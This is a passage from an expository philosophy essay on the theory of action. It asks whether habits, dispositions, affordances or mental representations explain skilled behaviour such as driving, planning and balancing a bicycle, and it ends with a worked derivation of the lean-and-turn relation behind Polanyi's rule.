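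The coasting driver is also a weaker counterexample to the standard theory than he seems. He leaves the controls alone because he is satisfied with where the car is going, and satisfaction is an attitude, so a causal theorist can say that he let the car roll on purpose. The driver must also be able to tell when something has gone wrong, and Frankfurt's account leaves open whether he must represent the right course to do so.

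### Explanation by habit

In *Habits in Action* (2002), Pollard thought that philosophers of action had neglected habits. He defined habitual action as behaviour that is repeated, automatic (it involves no deliberation or trying), and under people's control, which makes them responsible for it. In *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006), he gave the example of someone who misses a turning because she carried straight on "out of habit". This explains her action by something she regularly does in those circumstances and that repetition has made automatic, without mentioning what she wanted or believed.

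Often a movement can be explained both by habit and by the person's reason for making it. A commuter who turns left at a junction on Monday does so out of habit and also because the office is that way. If the commuter makes the same turn on Sunday, when not going to the office, only habit explains it.

Douskos distinguishes habits, which explain *why* someone did something, from skills, which explain *how* they managed it. Being able to play the lyre does not explain why someone is playing it now. Because habits can start an activity, they create a problem that subsidiary actions do not. Someone who gets out of bed and goes to rinse their face out of habit may have no larger intention that covers these small movements.

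Clarke answered with the example of Sam, who shaves every workday under a policy he adopted because he wants to look clean-shaven. When Sam finishes breakfast, he acquires, without reasoning, an intention to shave now, and this intention contains a plan for the whole routine. If Clarke is right, a commuter's policy of driving to work by a certain route might produce a new intention at the junction each morning.

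The Sunday turn is a counterexample to this proposal. If reaching the junction gives the driver an intention to drive to the office, the driver is heading there intentionally, which almost nobody believes. A defender of Clarke might say that the habit produced an intention at odds with the driver's other aims. Douskos replies that most defenders of the causal theory think a person's intentions ought to be consistent. The Sunday driver would then be irrational, but the mistake looks like a simple lapse of attention.

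The defender could reply that the habit produced only an intention to turn left at the junction. Douskos agrees that the driver turned left intentionally but headed for the office unintentionally, and this proposal fits that verdict. But such an intention would arise whenever the junction came into view, contain no plan beyond the turn and have no connection with the driver's reasons that day. That makes it hard to distinguish from a disposition to turn left there.

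Felletti holds that habitual actions are controlled but not intentional. On this view, a habit and a familiar situation explain these actions, and the causal theory still holds, but only for intentional actions. Felletti counts driving to work as part of a morning routine as a habit, but not driving in general. Accepting this view means giving up Davidson's principle that every action is intentional under some description.

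Some psychological evidence supports explaining the turn by habit alone. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reviewed research from several fields, including animal learning and human neuroscience, and concluded that settings, times of day and earlier steps in a sequence trigger habits directly, without activating the person's goals. But the psychologists Kruglanski and Szumowska, whose objection appears in the published discussion of *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, argued in 2020 that defining habits as independent of goals settles the matter by definition. Even if Wood and colleagues are right, a response that isn't triggered by a goal could still involve a representation, for instance of the movement to be made.

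### Control as matching a plan

Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, also explains action by control, but builds mental states into it. Agents have control over their behaviour when, in suitable circumstances, it repeatedly and flexibly matches their plans. The mental state that guides the behaviour has to meet three conditions:

1. It represents something as to be done.
2. It helps to move the agent towards that goal, and not by accident.
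3. It belongs to the agent, and not just to a part of the agent such as the early visual system.

On this view, acting intentionally means using enough control to bring one's behaviour close to a good plan. The flexibility requirement excludes lucky successes. A learner who panics and wrenches the wheel might happen to miss a fallen cyclist, but would have hit the cyclist if the fall had been a metre to the left. An experienced driver would have adjusted their steering and still missed the cyclist.

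Requiring that the state belong to the agent supplies what Frankfurt's account lacked, although Shepherd relies on an intuitive understanding of which states these are. He also requires that the state represent a goal, so controlled action involves representation by definition. This definition can't refute someone who thinks that skilled driving needs no representations, because Shepherd is openly building new concepts rather than analysing existing ones. He also allows that urges, emotional states and even certain perceptions might do the guiding. If seeing the gap beside the cyclist as somewhere to steer is such a perception, he and Dreyfus may disagree less about the swerve than they seem to.

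### Whether skill is knowledge of facts

Ryle denied that learning a skill could amount to discovering facts. Pavese and Beddor, in *Skills as Knowledge*, argue that having a skill *is* knowing facts of a certain kind:

1. Whenever people do something skilfully, they do it intentionally.
2. Whenever people do something intentionally, relevant intentions guide them, together with their knowledge of the means of doing it.
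3. So skilful action requires knowledge of the means.

The means are a sequence of actions that makes success sufficiently likely. Pavese and Beddor support the first premise with Ryle's contrast between a clown who tumbles on purpose and a clumsy person who tumbles by accident. For the second premise, they imagine a player in an escape room who must enter a ten-digit code. The player irrationally believes that his favourite number will work, types it in, and by luck is right. He had a suitable intention and a true belief, but he did not enter the correct code intentionally because, they say, he lacked knowledge.

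They also argue against the view that a skill is just a disposition to succeed. In one example, Susie smokes to annoy Joe. Joe does not mind the smoke, but he hates how she taps the packet, which she does without noticing whenever she smokes. Susie is therefore disposed to annoy Joe whenever she tries to, yet she is not skilled at it. A follower of Ryle could reply that her disposition is not many-sided enough, because if Joe stopped minding the tapping, she would not know what to change. But the follower would then have to explain what makes a real skill many-sided.

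Fast, unreflective actions look like counterexamples to the claim that skilful action is always intentional. Pavese and Beddor consider a basketball player who automatically catches any ball passed to them. If the player can adjust the catch to suit their goals and what they see, they are in control and the catch is intentional. If they would catch the ball even if this thwarted their goals, it is less clear that the catch is skilful. Likewise, a driver who swerves into a gap because it is empty has a kind of control that a driver who would have swerved just as hard into the path of a lorry lacks.

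Someone can know how a thing is done without being able to do it. Mary, who has never swum, watches an Olympic swimmer and correctly thinks that this is how to do the backstroke, but she still can't do it. Pavese and Beddor therefore add that skilled people know the means under a "practical mode of presentation". For a complex task, this means they represent it in terms of operations they can already carry out.

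Robertson and Hutto think that most of the explanation would have to come from this addition, and that the addition cannot provide it. Carlotta Pavese had proposed that practical modes of presentation are motor representations, the internal states that guide bodily movement. Robertson and Hutto object that replaying stored sequences of movements would not explain the variety of actions that skill requires. They suggest that flexible habits, working together, can explain skilled performance without any representations.

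Their suggestion is least convincing for events like the swerve. As Robertson and Hutto acknowledge, critics say skilled people adjust to things they have never been habituated to, and few drivers have practised steering round a fallen cyclist. In *Skilled Action Control*, Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2021) report that many theorists now prefer hybrid views. In some of these views, deliberate control handles strategy and automatic processes handle the movements, while in others the two interact throughout.

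Pavese and Beddor's examples show that skill takes more than reliable success, but it is less clear that the extra requirement is knowledge of a *fact*. Defenders of this kind of view accept that skilled people may be able to express what they know only by saying "I do it like this". If the driver can know the fact without being able to describe it any further, and must also be able to carry out the steps, it is hard to see what knowing the fact adds to that ability.

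### How the three cases come out

The table applies each account to the three cases, most of which the account's defenders did not discuss. Ryle's account and Robertson and Hutto's are about skill, so their row does not indicate whether a movement is an action.

| Account | Blink | Sunday turn | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Not an action | An action if an attitude caused the left turn | An action if the wish to avoid the cyclist caused it |
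| Searle | Not an action | An action if there was an intention-in-action to turn | An action, with no prior intention |
| Clarke | Not an action | An action if the habit produced an intention to turn | An action, covered by the intention to drive |
| Frankfurt | Not an action, because a mechanism guides it | An action, because the driver could have corrected it | An action, because the driver guides the steering |
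| Pollard | Not an action | An action that a habit explains | An action that a habit explains only if the driver has done it often |
| Felletti | Not an action | A controlled action, but not intentional | An action, with parts that may be habitual |
| Shepherd | Not an action | Uncontrolled relative to the plan to visit the friend | An action if it flexibly matches a plan |
| Pavese and Beddor | Not an action | Going towards the office is not intentional | Skilful and intentional if it is sensitive to the driver's goals |
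| Ryle; Robertson and Hutto | No skill | Habit | Skill, which Robertson and Hutto trace to flexible habits |

On both Davidson's and Frankfurt's accounts, the driver's blink is not an action, but for different reasons. Davidson's reason is that no attitude of the driver's caused it in the right way, and Frankfurt's is that the driver did not guide it. Suppose the driver learned to keep their eyes open when stones hit the windscreen, and usually managed it. A blink that happened anyway would still seem to be a reflex, although the driver had some power to prevent it. This is a further reason to think that action takes more than a power to intervene.

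The accounts differ most over the Sunday turn, because the driver had power over the movement but no aim that it served. The driver steered round the corner and could have gone straight on, which is enough for Frankfurt to count the turn as an action. Philosophers who require a guiding attitude can point only to the very small intention to turn left here. The driver who coasts downhill leaves the car alone because all is well, whereas the Sunday driver carries on because they have not noticed that anything is wrong. If both are guiding their cars, then guidance does not require the agent to keep track of whether the movement suits their aims.

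All these philosophers can accept that the swerve is an action, but they disagree about what makes it one. Habit explains the swerve poorly if the driver has never met a fallen cyclist before. Pollard could appeal to the driver's practised steering, since, as Douskos objects, he does not separate habits from bodily skills. But practised steering explains how the driver got round the cyclist but not why. The obvious reason is that the driver wanted to avoid hitting someone.

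Neither the Sunday turn nor the swerve clearly supports the argument that skilled coping shows agency without representations. The Sunday turn is the better candidate for an action without a suitable intention, but it is not skilled coping, because taking the road to the office is a poor response to the driver's situation. The swerve is an excellent response, but defenders of the standard theory can easily find a desire that would make sense of it.

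## Whether behavioural dispositions explain skill more economically than representations

Opponents of mental representations would say that a desire behind the swerve is one part too many, because practised dispositions and the road itself already explain the movement. This is the economy argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the argument comes to this:

1. Explaining skilled coping by representations is costly, because agents would have to process a great deal of information.
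2. It is also clumsy, because it fills the agent with an implausible number of very specific states.
3. Philosophers have not agreed on an account of mental representation, and there is no obvious reason to expect that they will.
4. Behavioural dispositions and direct guidance by features of the situation are enough to explain skilled coping.
5. So we should explain skilled coping without representations.

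Premise 4 matters most. If nothing cheaper can explain the driving, the expense of representations is no reason to give them up.

### Robots, affordances and living things

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the argument its best-known engineering form in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation*, which shares its title with Dreyfus's later paper. Many earlier mobile robots built an internal map from their sensor readings and planned a path across it before moving. Brooks instead built robots from layers that each linked sensing to movement. In one design, which had no central map, the lowest layer steered the robot away from obstacles, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it detected. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can look at a wall again doesn't need to store a description of it.

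These robots showed that a machine can get around a cluttered room without a map. But they did much less than a driver does, and an engineer's success with a method does not show that people use it. Other opponents of representations drew on dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time, and cited devices such as James Watt's governor, which steadies a steam engine through a mechanical linkage.

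Ecological psychologists use the term *affordance* to explain how a situation might guide someone directly. An affordance is something the surroundings allow a creature with a particular body and abilities to do. A step affords climbing to someone whose legs are long enough, and a gap between parked cars affords passing to the driver of a narrow car. Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin, in *Distal Engagement*, give the example of reaching for a cup. A small cup nearby and a large one further off can produce images of the same size. But when people move their heads, near objects shift across the view faster than distant ones, and on the ecological account detecting this difference is enough to tell whether the cup is within reach, without first working out its distance. On this approach, the affordance and the driver's dispositions together explain the driver's movement, because the gap guides the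 car and practice has made the driver responsive to gaps.

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, make the enactive case from biology: a living thing has its own purposes because it has to keep rebuilding itself to survive, and it can relate to its surroundings through its needs without representing them. They think a thermostat or computer, whose goals are programmed by a designer, does have to rely on internal representations. People who use the economy argument to support agency in machines therefore can't simply borrow the enactive version. Brooks's robots are more useful to them, although the robots are also hard to reconcile with Kiverstein and Rietveld's claim about machines.

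Premise 3 loses much of its force because, as Schlosser points out, there is no agreed definition of affordances either. If disagreement about a basic notion counts against one side, it counts against both. The premise does point to a real difficulty, since philosophers have struggled to explain how a brain state that merely varies with something could also be right or wrong about it. The number of rings in a tree varies with the tree's age, but the rings cannot be mistaken about it, whereas a person can misremember a green wall as blue.

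### A left turn explained in two ways

Suppose a commuter in Britain turns left into a side road on the way to the office. The table lists what a simple version of each explanation would have to posit.

| Part of the turn | Explanation by beliefs, desires and intentions | Explanation by dispositions and direct guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Taking this road | A belief that the office is this way and an intention to go there | A tendency to turn left at this junction |
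| Signalling | A belief about which way to push the stalk and an intention to push it | A tendency to signal before turning |
| Slowing down | Beliefs about the present speed and a safe speed, and an intention to brake | A tendency to brake when the corner seems to approach too fast |
| Waiting for a pedestrian | A belief that someone is crossing and a desire not to hit them | A tendency to stop for people in the road |
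| Steering round | Beliefs about the positions of the car and kerb, and an intention for each change in the wheel's angle | A tendency to turn the wheel as the visible kerb curves |

The middle column has many entries, and a complete version would have even more, because each change in the wheel's angle involves several movements of the arms and hands. Opponents of representations are referring to this complexity when they call the explanation clumsy.

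But the right-hand column looks tidy partly because each entry covers a large range of responses. The tendency to brake has to produce gentle braking on a dry road, earlier braking on a wet one and perhaps no braking at all when a lorry is close behind. Ryle would have called this a single many-sided disposition, but someone else could count a hundred narrower ones, and it is hard to see how to decide between the two counts.

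The entries for taking the road and signalling have a further problem. The commuter passes dozens of side roads without signalling, so the tendency to signal must depend on whether the commuter is about to turn. The tendency to turn left at this junction explains Monday's drive to work, but it would also take the commuter towards the office on a Sunday visit to a friend. The commuter usually goes the correct way on both days, and the junction looks the same, so something else that differs between Monday and Sunday must explain the choice.

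### States, kinds of state and processing

Which explanation is more economical depends on what we count, and counting individual states can favour representations. Suppose a driver knows ten facts about local roads, such as that a bridge is closed, and might be heading for any of twenty destinations. If each combination of fact and destination needs its own disposition, the driver could need up to 200. If the driver represents the facts and destinations separately, 30 states are enough, plus some process for combining them. Learning about another closed road then adds one state instead of up to twenty dispositions.

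Whether dispositions explain skill more simply than representations depends on the task. When a car drifts towards the verge, steering back is nearly always right, wherever the driver is going, so a disposition may well be the simpler explanation. Choosing a route is different, because the right response to the same junction changes with the driver's aims.

If we count *kinds* of state, opponents who reject representations altogether have the more economical theory, since they need only dispositions. Defenders of representations need dispositions as well, because believing that a bend is sharp makes no difference to what a driver does unless the driver is disposed to act on the belief. Most opponents, however, accept that people need representations to plan a holiday. Their theory of human action therefore contains both kinds of state, so explaining steering by dispositions alone does not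 reduce the number of kinds.

How much processing happens inside a driver is an empirical question, and leaving it out of an explanation does not show that there is little of it. Nor does a fast response rule out the brain's use of an internal model. Shepherd, in *Bodily Skill*, describes research on the long-latency stretch reflex, which occurs roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds after something jolts a limb and involves processing that people are rarely aware of. In 2018, Weiler and colleagues jolted people's arms during reaching tasks that required different wrist movements. The reflex acted on whichever wrist muscles would help the person reach the target, and did so without training.

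Weiler and colleagues concluded that the circuits behind the reflex use an internal model of how the arm's joints affect one another. Maeda and colleagues found further support in 2020 by repeatedly jolting the arms of people who were not trying to move. The reflex adapted, and the adaptation carried over to the same people's voluntary reaching, as we should expect if both draw on the same model. An opponent might still describe that model as a well-tuned set of connections and deny that it is *about* the arm. Even so, the experiments weaken premise 1, because they suggest that the nervous system can use something like a model quickly and without noticeable effort.

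Some researchers try to compare economy exactly by asking which explanation gives the shortest full description of a system's behaviour. The usual argument that dispositions explain skill more economically than representations includes no such measure. It relies on the impression that representational explanations involve more parts, which comes partly from how much detail we use to describe each side.

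### Motor schemata and comparators

Defenders of representations also deny that their explanation is as uneconomical as the table suggests. A driver doesn't have to consult each belief and intention, any more than Davidson's cook had to reason about the sage. In one version of this reply, which Schlosser associates with the philosopher Alfred Mele, people need only be *able* to become aware of an intention that guides them. This version reduces the thinking involved but not the number of states, because the driver still has hundreds of intentions even if they go unnoticed.

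Motor schemata, like the one that guides a practised guitarist's fingers, are meant to deal with the numbers. Schlosser describes them as, roughly, sets of commands. Many theorists combine them with a *comparator*, a system that checks movements against predictions. In outline, the commuter's left turn would go like this:

1. The commuter's intention to drive to the office, together with the sight of the junction, activates a practised schema for turning left.
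2. The schema sends commands to the muscles that move the wheel.
3. An internal model uses a copy of those commands to predict how the arms will move and what the commuter will see and feel.
4. Signals from the eyes, muscles and joints arrive slightly later.
5. The comparator checks these signals against the prediction and the goal. If the steering is stiff and the wheel has turned less than predicted, the system adjusts the commands.
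6. If the same error keeps occurring, for example because the commuter has bought a new car, the schema gradually changes.

On this account, as in Clarke's reply about shoelaces, one intention covers many small movements, while a few schemata and a comparator determine the details. This answers premise 2 well if the complaint is about too many beliefs and intentions, but less convincingly if it is about representations in general, because the account moves many of them to a lower level without clearly reducing their number. Schlosser himself thinks the reply results only in a stand-off, since it offers an alternative explanation of skilled coping without refuting the original one.

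He does credit it with explaining why skills are effortful and clumsy at first and become easier with practice. But Dreyfus can explain this too, because on his account beginners follow rules and experts don't. A finger-tapping experiment by Popp and colleagues (2020), which Shepherd also describes, is more direct evidence that internal structures shape practised movement. People learned the same sequences of key presses, but some divided them into chunks that suited the way fingers move, and others into awkward chunks. Those with awkward chunks did worse at the start and were still doing worse after ten days of practice. They overcame the handicap only with enough further practice, by finding their own ways of performing each sequence.

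The way people first divided up the sequence evidently continued to affect their movements. A defender of dispositions could reply that the two groups had practised different habits, each linking the presses within a chunk. The experiment therefore supports some internal organisation but does not show that this organisation represents anything.

Schemata also raise a problem that could strengthen the economy argument. An intention to turn left at the church has content that the driver could put into a sentence, while a motor schema specifies movements in some other form. The philosophers Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia called the question of how the two work together the *interface problem*. Shepherd reviews several proposed solutions. On one, intentions contain concepts of actions that are linked to particular schemata. On another, intentions only bias the settings of motor representations,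 such as how fast or how far to move. There is no agreed solution, and an explanation that used only dispositions would not need one.

### Whether citing a disposition explains anything

Saying that a driver braked because of a disposition to brake can seem empty. A would-be doctor in a comedy by Molière gives a similarly empty explanation when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep.

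This objection is only partly fair. The explanation implies that the driver would brake in similar conditions tomorrow, and that today's braking was not a fluke caused by a leg cramp. Similarly, in Pollard's example of the woman who missed her turning out of habit, the appeal to habit rules out a decision to go another way. But the disposition does not explain how the driver brakes by the right amount. Calling a glass brittle explains why it broke when dropped, but not why it is brittle. Just as a physicist has to study the glass's structure to explain its brittleness, we have to study what happens inside the driver to find out what underlies the disposition.

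A dispositional explanation is more substantial if it specifies how the situation directly guides behaviour. A theory might hold that drivers turn the wheel in proportion to the angle between the car's heading and the visible edge of the road. This predicts how they will steer round unfamiliar bends, and that they will have trouble when the edge is out of sight. The theory does more than restate the behaviour, because these predictions could turn out to be false.

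David Kaplan and Carl Craver argue that a mathematical description of behaviour, even one that predicts well, explains the behaviour only if its terms correspond to interacting parts of an underlying mechanism. Schlosser is inclined to agree, but most supporters of the dynamical approach would not, because they think their equations describe the person and the surroundings as a single system. If Kaplan and Craver are right, an accurate steering formula does not explain the driver's skill until someone finds the mechanism behind it.

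Explanations by representation can be empty too. Saying that a driver turned the wheel that far because a schema specified it, without independent evidence of the schema, explains no more than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". In *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, Degenaar and Myin similarly object to calling an inner state a representation simply because it plays a part in a certain kind of task. If we did so, no finding about the brain could count for or against the claim that the state is a representation.

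### Whether dispositions and beliefs are rivals

The economy argument assumes that dispositions and mental states compete to explain the same behaviour. On *dispositional theories of belief*, they do not, because believing something is having a suitable set of dispositions. Ryle thought that believing the ice is dangerously thin involves being prone to skate warily and to warn others. Eric Schwitzgebel has defended a newer version that adds dispositions to have certain thoughts and feelings, such as surprise if the ice holds a lorry.

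If these theories are right, the tendency to slow down before a corner may be part of believing that the corner is sharp. A defender of the standard theory of action could then accept much of the right-hand column of the table as a description of the driver's beliefs and desires, but would still have to explain how a disposition can cause a movement, as the standard theory requires. Davidson suggested that the onset of a disposition is an event and can therefore be a cause.

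The older versions face a well-known difficulty because no single pattern of behaviour goes with a given belief. People who believe that a corner is sharp usually slow down, but someone who wants to frighten a passenger may speed up. The effect of a belief on behaviour depends on what people want and what else they believe, so we can't define the belief by a list of situations and responses. Schlosser rejects analysing mental states as behavioural dispositions, but he accepts that this might work for very simple intentions. Someone who decides to invite a friend to dinner when they next meet at work might just have acquired a disposition to ask when the friend appears.

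Whether dispositions compete with representations also depends on the kind of representation. Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, distinguishes "cognitive representations" from beliefs, desires and other mental states that people know from introspection. Cognitive representations are content-carrying states below the level of awareness, which cognitive scientists posit to explain behaviour. A driver's belief might consist of dispositions even if cognitive representations sustain all of those dispositions.

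The dispute between Dennett's instrumentalism and realism also matters here, and Shea's *Representation and Agency* describes the same division in work on AI systems. If instrumentalists are right, representing is just having the right pattern of dispositions, so explaining driving by dispositions can't show that drivers lack representations. If realists are right, it can, but only if no representations underlie the dispositions, and we can't tell from the table whether any do. The line between dispositions and representations is even less clear if, as one recent theorem implies, a predictive model of the surroundings can be extracted from the dispositions of any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

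### Tasks that seem to need representations

In 1994, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio accepted that Brooks's robots managed without representations but denied that the result would generalise. In every successful example, they argued, the surroundings supplied a signal that the robot could respond to. They called tasks without a usable signal *representation-hungry*, and distinguished two sorts:

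- In some tasks, what guides the behaviour is **absent**. It may be out of sight, in the future, or something that never happens at all.
- In other tasks, what guides the behaviour is **abstract**. The things that call for the same response are present but have little in common physically. The Pope's possessions are an example, since nothing in their appearance marks a ring and a robe as belonging to one man.

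Clark and Toribio described how macaques avoid fighting a macaque that has groomed a high-ranking female, since she tends to support her groomer in a fight. They do this long after they saw the grooming, when nothing in front of them shows who groomed whom.

Driving involves both sorts of task. A driver who turns off early because of a closed bridge responds to something absent. A driver who slows down for anything that might suddenly move into the road responds to something abstract, since a parked taxi, a loose dog and a child on a scooter look nothing alike. Keeping to a clearly marked lane requires neither kind of response. Clark and Toribio's point therefore shows that successfully explaining lane-keeping without representations is weak evidence about the rest of driving, though it doesn't show that lane-keeping itself involves them.

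Degenaar and Myin reply that absence and abstractness are not in themselves reasons to posit representations. They imagine someone who has walked round a sideboard in the hall for years. One day somebody removes the sideboard, and the person takes the same curved path in the dark without noticing the change. The person is doing exactly what they did before, so if they needed no representation of the sideboard while it was there, it would be strange if they needed one now that it is gone.

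Degenaar and Myin treat visual imagination similarly. On one theory, people who picture an object partly re-enact seeing it, including some of the eye movements. If seeing does not involve representations, re-enacting it need not either. Clark had argued that in abstract tasks, very different signals must lead to a common inner state that stands for what they share. Degenaar and Myin reply that many causes can have a common effect without the effect representing them. A piece of iron moves when someone pushes it, blows on it or attracts it with a magnet, and its movement does not represent any of these.

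The sideboard example shows that behaviour can fit an absent object without representing it, but it works because the person's behaviour has not changed. Likewise, a driver may still slow down for a speed bump that the council removed last week. But old habits of movement do not explain why a driver who hears on the radio that a bridge is closed turns onto a different road for the first time, at a junction miles from the bridge.

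The reply about imagination also covers only part of what Clark and Toribio had in mind. Schlosser objects that it gives no indication of how people reason about hypothetical cases or deliberate about the future. Facchin adds that Clark and Toribio claimed only that nobody had yet explained these tasks without representations, not that representations were necessary for them, and showing that such an explanation is possible doesn't provide one. Facchin, himself an opponent of representations, responds that the challenge rests on a false assumption, because the information people need for such tasks is generally available in their surroundings.

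### Planning and the modest position

Schlosser argues that planning would remain a problem even if Degenaar and Myin were right about the absent and the abstract. A person thinks about next April now, but planning also involves acting on that thought later, often in very different circumstances. Suppose someone decides to take a beach holiday in April. Over the following months they choose a country, compare flights, book leave and get up early to catch a plane. Something has to connect the decision with these later actions, and Schlosser thinks the obvious candidate is an intention that represents the goal and that the person can fill in step by step.

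He then goes through the alternatives that opponents of representations have to offer:

- **Affordances** explain how present circumstances guide action, but a plan keeps guiding people as their circumstances change.
- **Re-enactment** might explain deliberation, but people don't have to repeat their deliberation at every stage. Someone who gets up to catch a plane need not go over their reasons for travelling.
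- **Habits** can't explain a first holiday of this kind. Every step may be habitual, from calling a taxi to boarding the plane, while the combination is new.
- **Other dispositions** can form in a single moment, as with the dinner invitation. But an intention to go somewhere with beautiful beaches doesn't yet specify any action, so there is no particular behaviour for the person to be disposed towards.
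- **Dynamical systems theory** could treat an intention as a state towards which the system tends to move. If that state belongs to the person and the surroundings together, it is too unstable to last until April, because the surroundings keep changing. If it belongs to the person alone, it must be either a disposition or a representation.

The weakest step in Schlosser's argument concerns dispositions. A vague intention might be a disposition to acquire more specific dispositions. For example, the person might now be disposed to look at advertisements for beach hotels, to ask friends for suggestions and, after finding a good offer, to become disposed to book it. Schlosser allows that dispositions can be somewhat flexible but denies that this is enough to account for such abstract plans. An opponent could fairly ask where the limit lies. But if a set of dispositions stays directed at the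 same distant goal while its details change, and combines with whatever else the person learns, it begins to look very like an intention. Schlosser doesn't claim to have shown that an explanation without representations is impossible, only that nobody has even sketched one.

He also turns the argument against *modest* opponents, who think that planning needs representations but skilled coping does not. According to Schlosser, they are committed to three claims that cannot all be true:

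1. Explaining skilled coping does not require representations.
2. Longer-term intentions and plans often initiate, guide or constrain skilled coping.
3. Those intentions and plans are representations.

People usually change gear to get somewhere. Even unplanned activities such as whistling have to fit people's plans, since most people don't whistle during a meeting. If plans help to explain skilled coping, and plans are representations, then a full explanation of skilled coping must include representations. For this reason, Schlosser calls the modest position unstable.

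Dreyfus tried to avoid the problem by saying that plans "simply trigger" skilled coping, which then runs without them. Schlosser replies that a trigger is still part of the explanation, and that plans seem to keep guiding people while they act. A commuter who is late may take a corner faster than usual, and one with a sleeping baby in the back may take the same corner very gently.

A modest opponent can reply by distinguishing *why* the commuter turns left from *how* the commuter gets round the corner. A represented plan could explain the first, and dispositions and the visible kerb the second. The sleeping baby makes this distinction harder to maintain, because the plan affects how the commuter steers. But the plan might only adjust the dispositions, as a dial changes the temperature at which a heater comes on, without any further representation in the steering itself. The modest position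 is defensible in this form if its proponents can explain how a plan adjusts dispositions, which is a version of the interface problem they hoped to avoid.

This reply gives up part of the economy argument. According to Premise 4, dispositions and the situation are enough to explain skilled coping. The modest opponent now accepts that they explain the steering but not why the commuter took this road, and the person who turned left was steering and taking this road at the same time.

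### Ecological and enactive accounts of plans

More radical opponents reject the claim that plans are representations. Kiverstein and Rietveld give the example of someone at work who has to catch the 17.30 train to be home for dinner with the family. The train is across town and will not leave for hours, but the person's watch is present now, and the office door, the usual route and the station will each be present in turn. On their account, affordances are nested inside one another, and a skilled person stays coordinated with the distant train by responding to each nearby affordance at the right moment. They therefore deny any sharp divide between responding to what is present and thinking about what is absent.

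Bruineberg, Chemero and Rietveld (2018) develop the same approach in *General ecological information supports engagement with affordances for ‘higher’ cognition*. They compare such cases with an animal that finds food by following a scent, since the scent is reliably connected with food the animal does not yet sense. *Situated anticipation* (van Dijk and Rietveld, 2018) extends the account to architects who work towards an installation over many months, and describes the possibility of making it as unfolding during the work. Plans do often take shape in this way, and James and Froese (2025) observe that carrying out a long-term intention rarely means following a plan laid down in advance. This is no objection to Schlosser, however, because the holidaymaker in his example starts with little more than a month and a beach in mind.

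Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin sympathise with this approach but think it leaves out intention. One person sees that it is ten past five and hurries to the station, while a colleague who is staying late sees the same watch and ignores it. Both know how to catch a train. The train is relevant to the first person because they already intend to go home for dinner, so the account assumes what it was supposed to explain.

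Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin try to fill the gap with language. People first learn to regulate one another by speaking, then to regulate themselves in the same way. In one of their examples, having a car makes a burrito across town reachable, but the driver remembers some errands and tells themselves to do those first. The reminder changes which opportunities stand out on the road. They regard the long-term intention as part of this continuing self-regulation, not a separate inner state that represents the errands. *Intentions in ecological psychology (2024)* instead draws on Anscombe, whose theory offers a way to understand intentions without treating them as representational states.

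The appeal to language explains more than the watch does, because two people who see the same road may have told themselves different things. But a reminder takes only a few seconds, and the errands may take all afternoon. If the driver passes the turning for the burrito twenty minutes later without another reminder, something about the driver must have lasted. Schlosser had already raised this difficulty for theories that explain planning by skills acquired through language. Whatever lasts is either a disposition or a representation, and he thinks dispositions cannot explain planning. Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin could answer that the lasting state is a disposition that language makes unusually flexible. They would then need to show how this disposition can keep the driver on course for the post office through an unfamiliar diversion.

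## What mathematical models show about balancing a bicycle

Running a series of errands is hard to explain by dispositions alone, but keeping a bicycle upright looks much easier. Riders do it without deliberating, and the lean they have to correct is always present. Balancing is also a problem in mechanics, so engineers can work out what a rider or a machine has to do.

### Steering into the fall

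A bicycle is balanced when the centre of mass of the bicycle and rider is directly above the line between the two points where the tyres touch the ground. Once it leans, gravity pulls it further over. Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues (2011), in *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects*, explain that steering prevents the fall. If the bicycle starts to fall to the left, the rider steers left, and the wheels curve left until they are back under the rider. Someone balancing a broomstick on an open hand does much the same by moving the hand under the falling stick. Bending the body also helps, but only slightly in ordinary riding.

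Steering moves the wheels sideways in two ways. Holding the handlebars at an angle makes the bicycle follow a circle, and the act of turning them swings the front wheel further to the side. If the rear wheel always turned parallel to the front one, only the act of turning would have an effect. Such a bicycle is easy to balance but can't go round a corner. According to the Swiss Physical Society's *Physics of bicycle riding*, the act of turning matters most at very low speed. The force from following a circle depends on the square of the speed, so it fades faster than the force from turning the handlebars as the bicycle slows down.

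### The steady turn and Polanyi's rule

A bicycle can also lean without falling if it is turning. Suppose a bicycle and rider of total mass m go round a circle of radius r at speed v, leaning at a constant angle. Let L be the distance from the ground to their centre of mass, measured along the lean, and let g be the acceleration due to gravity.

1. The road pushes up on the tyres with a force equal to the weight, mg. This force acts at a distance L sin(lean) to one side of the centre of mass, so it tends to tip the bicycle further over, with a turning effect of mg × L sin(lean).
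2. To follow the circle, the bicycle needs a sideways force of mv²/r, which the road also supplies at the tyres. This force acts L cos(lean) below the centre of mass and tends to tip the bicycle upright, with a turning effect of (mv²/r) × L cos(lean).
3. The lean stays constant only if the two effects are equal, so mg × L sin(lean) = (mv²/r) × L cos(lean).
4. Cancelling m and L and dividing by g cos(lean) gives **tan(lean) = v²/(g·r)**.

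At 5 metres per second (18 km/h) and 5 degrees of lean, the turn radius is r = 25/(9.81 × 0.0875), or about 29 metres. At twice the speed and the same lean, the radius is four times as large, about 117 metres. The rider's weight and height don't affect the radius because both cancel out.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made this relation famous in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). The curvature of a path is 1/r, so for a given lean it is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Polanyi pointed out that cyclists follow this rule although hardly any of them know it. Telling learners the rule would not help them, since nobody can do the calculation while riding, and the rule leaves out other factors in balance. He used the example to argue that people know more than they can put into words.

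Every bicycle in a steady turn satisfies the equation, even one without a rider, because otherwise it would be tipping to one side. The fact that a cyclist's path fits Polanyi's rule is therefore no evidence that the cyclist "obeys" it in the sense of representing the rule or using it to work out the right curvature from the speed and the lean.

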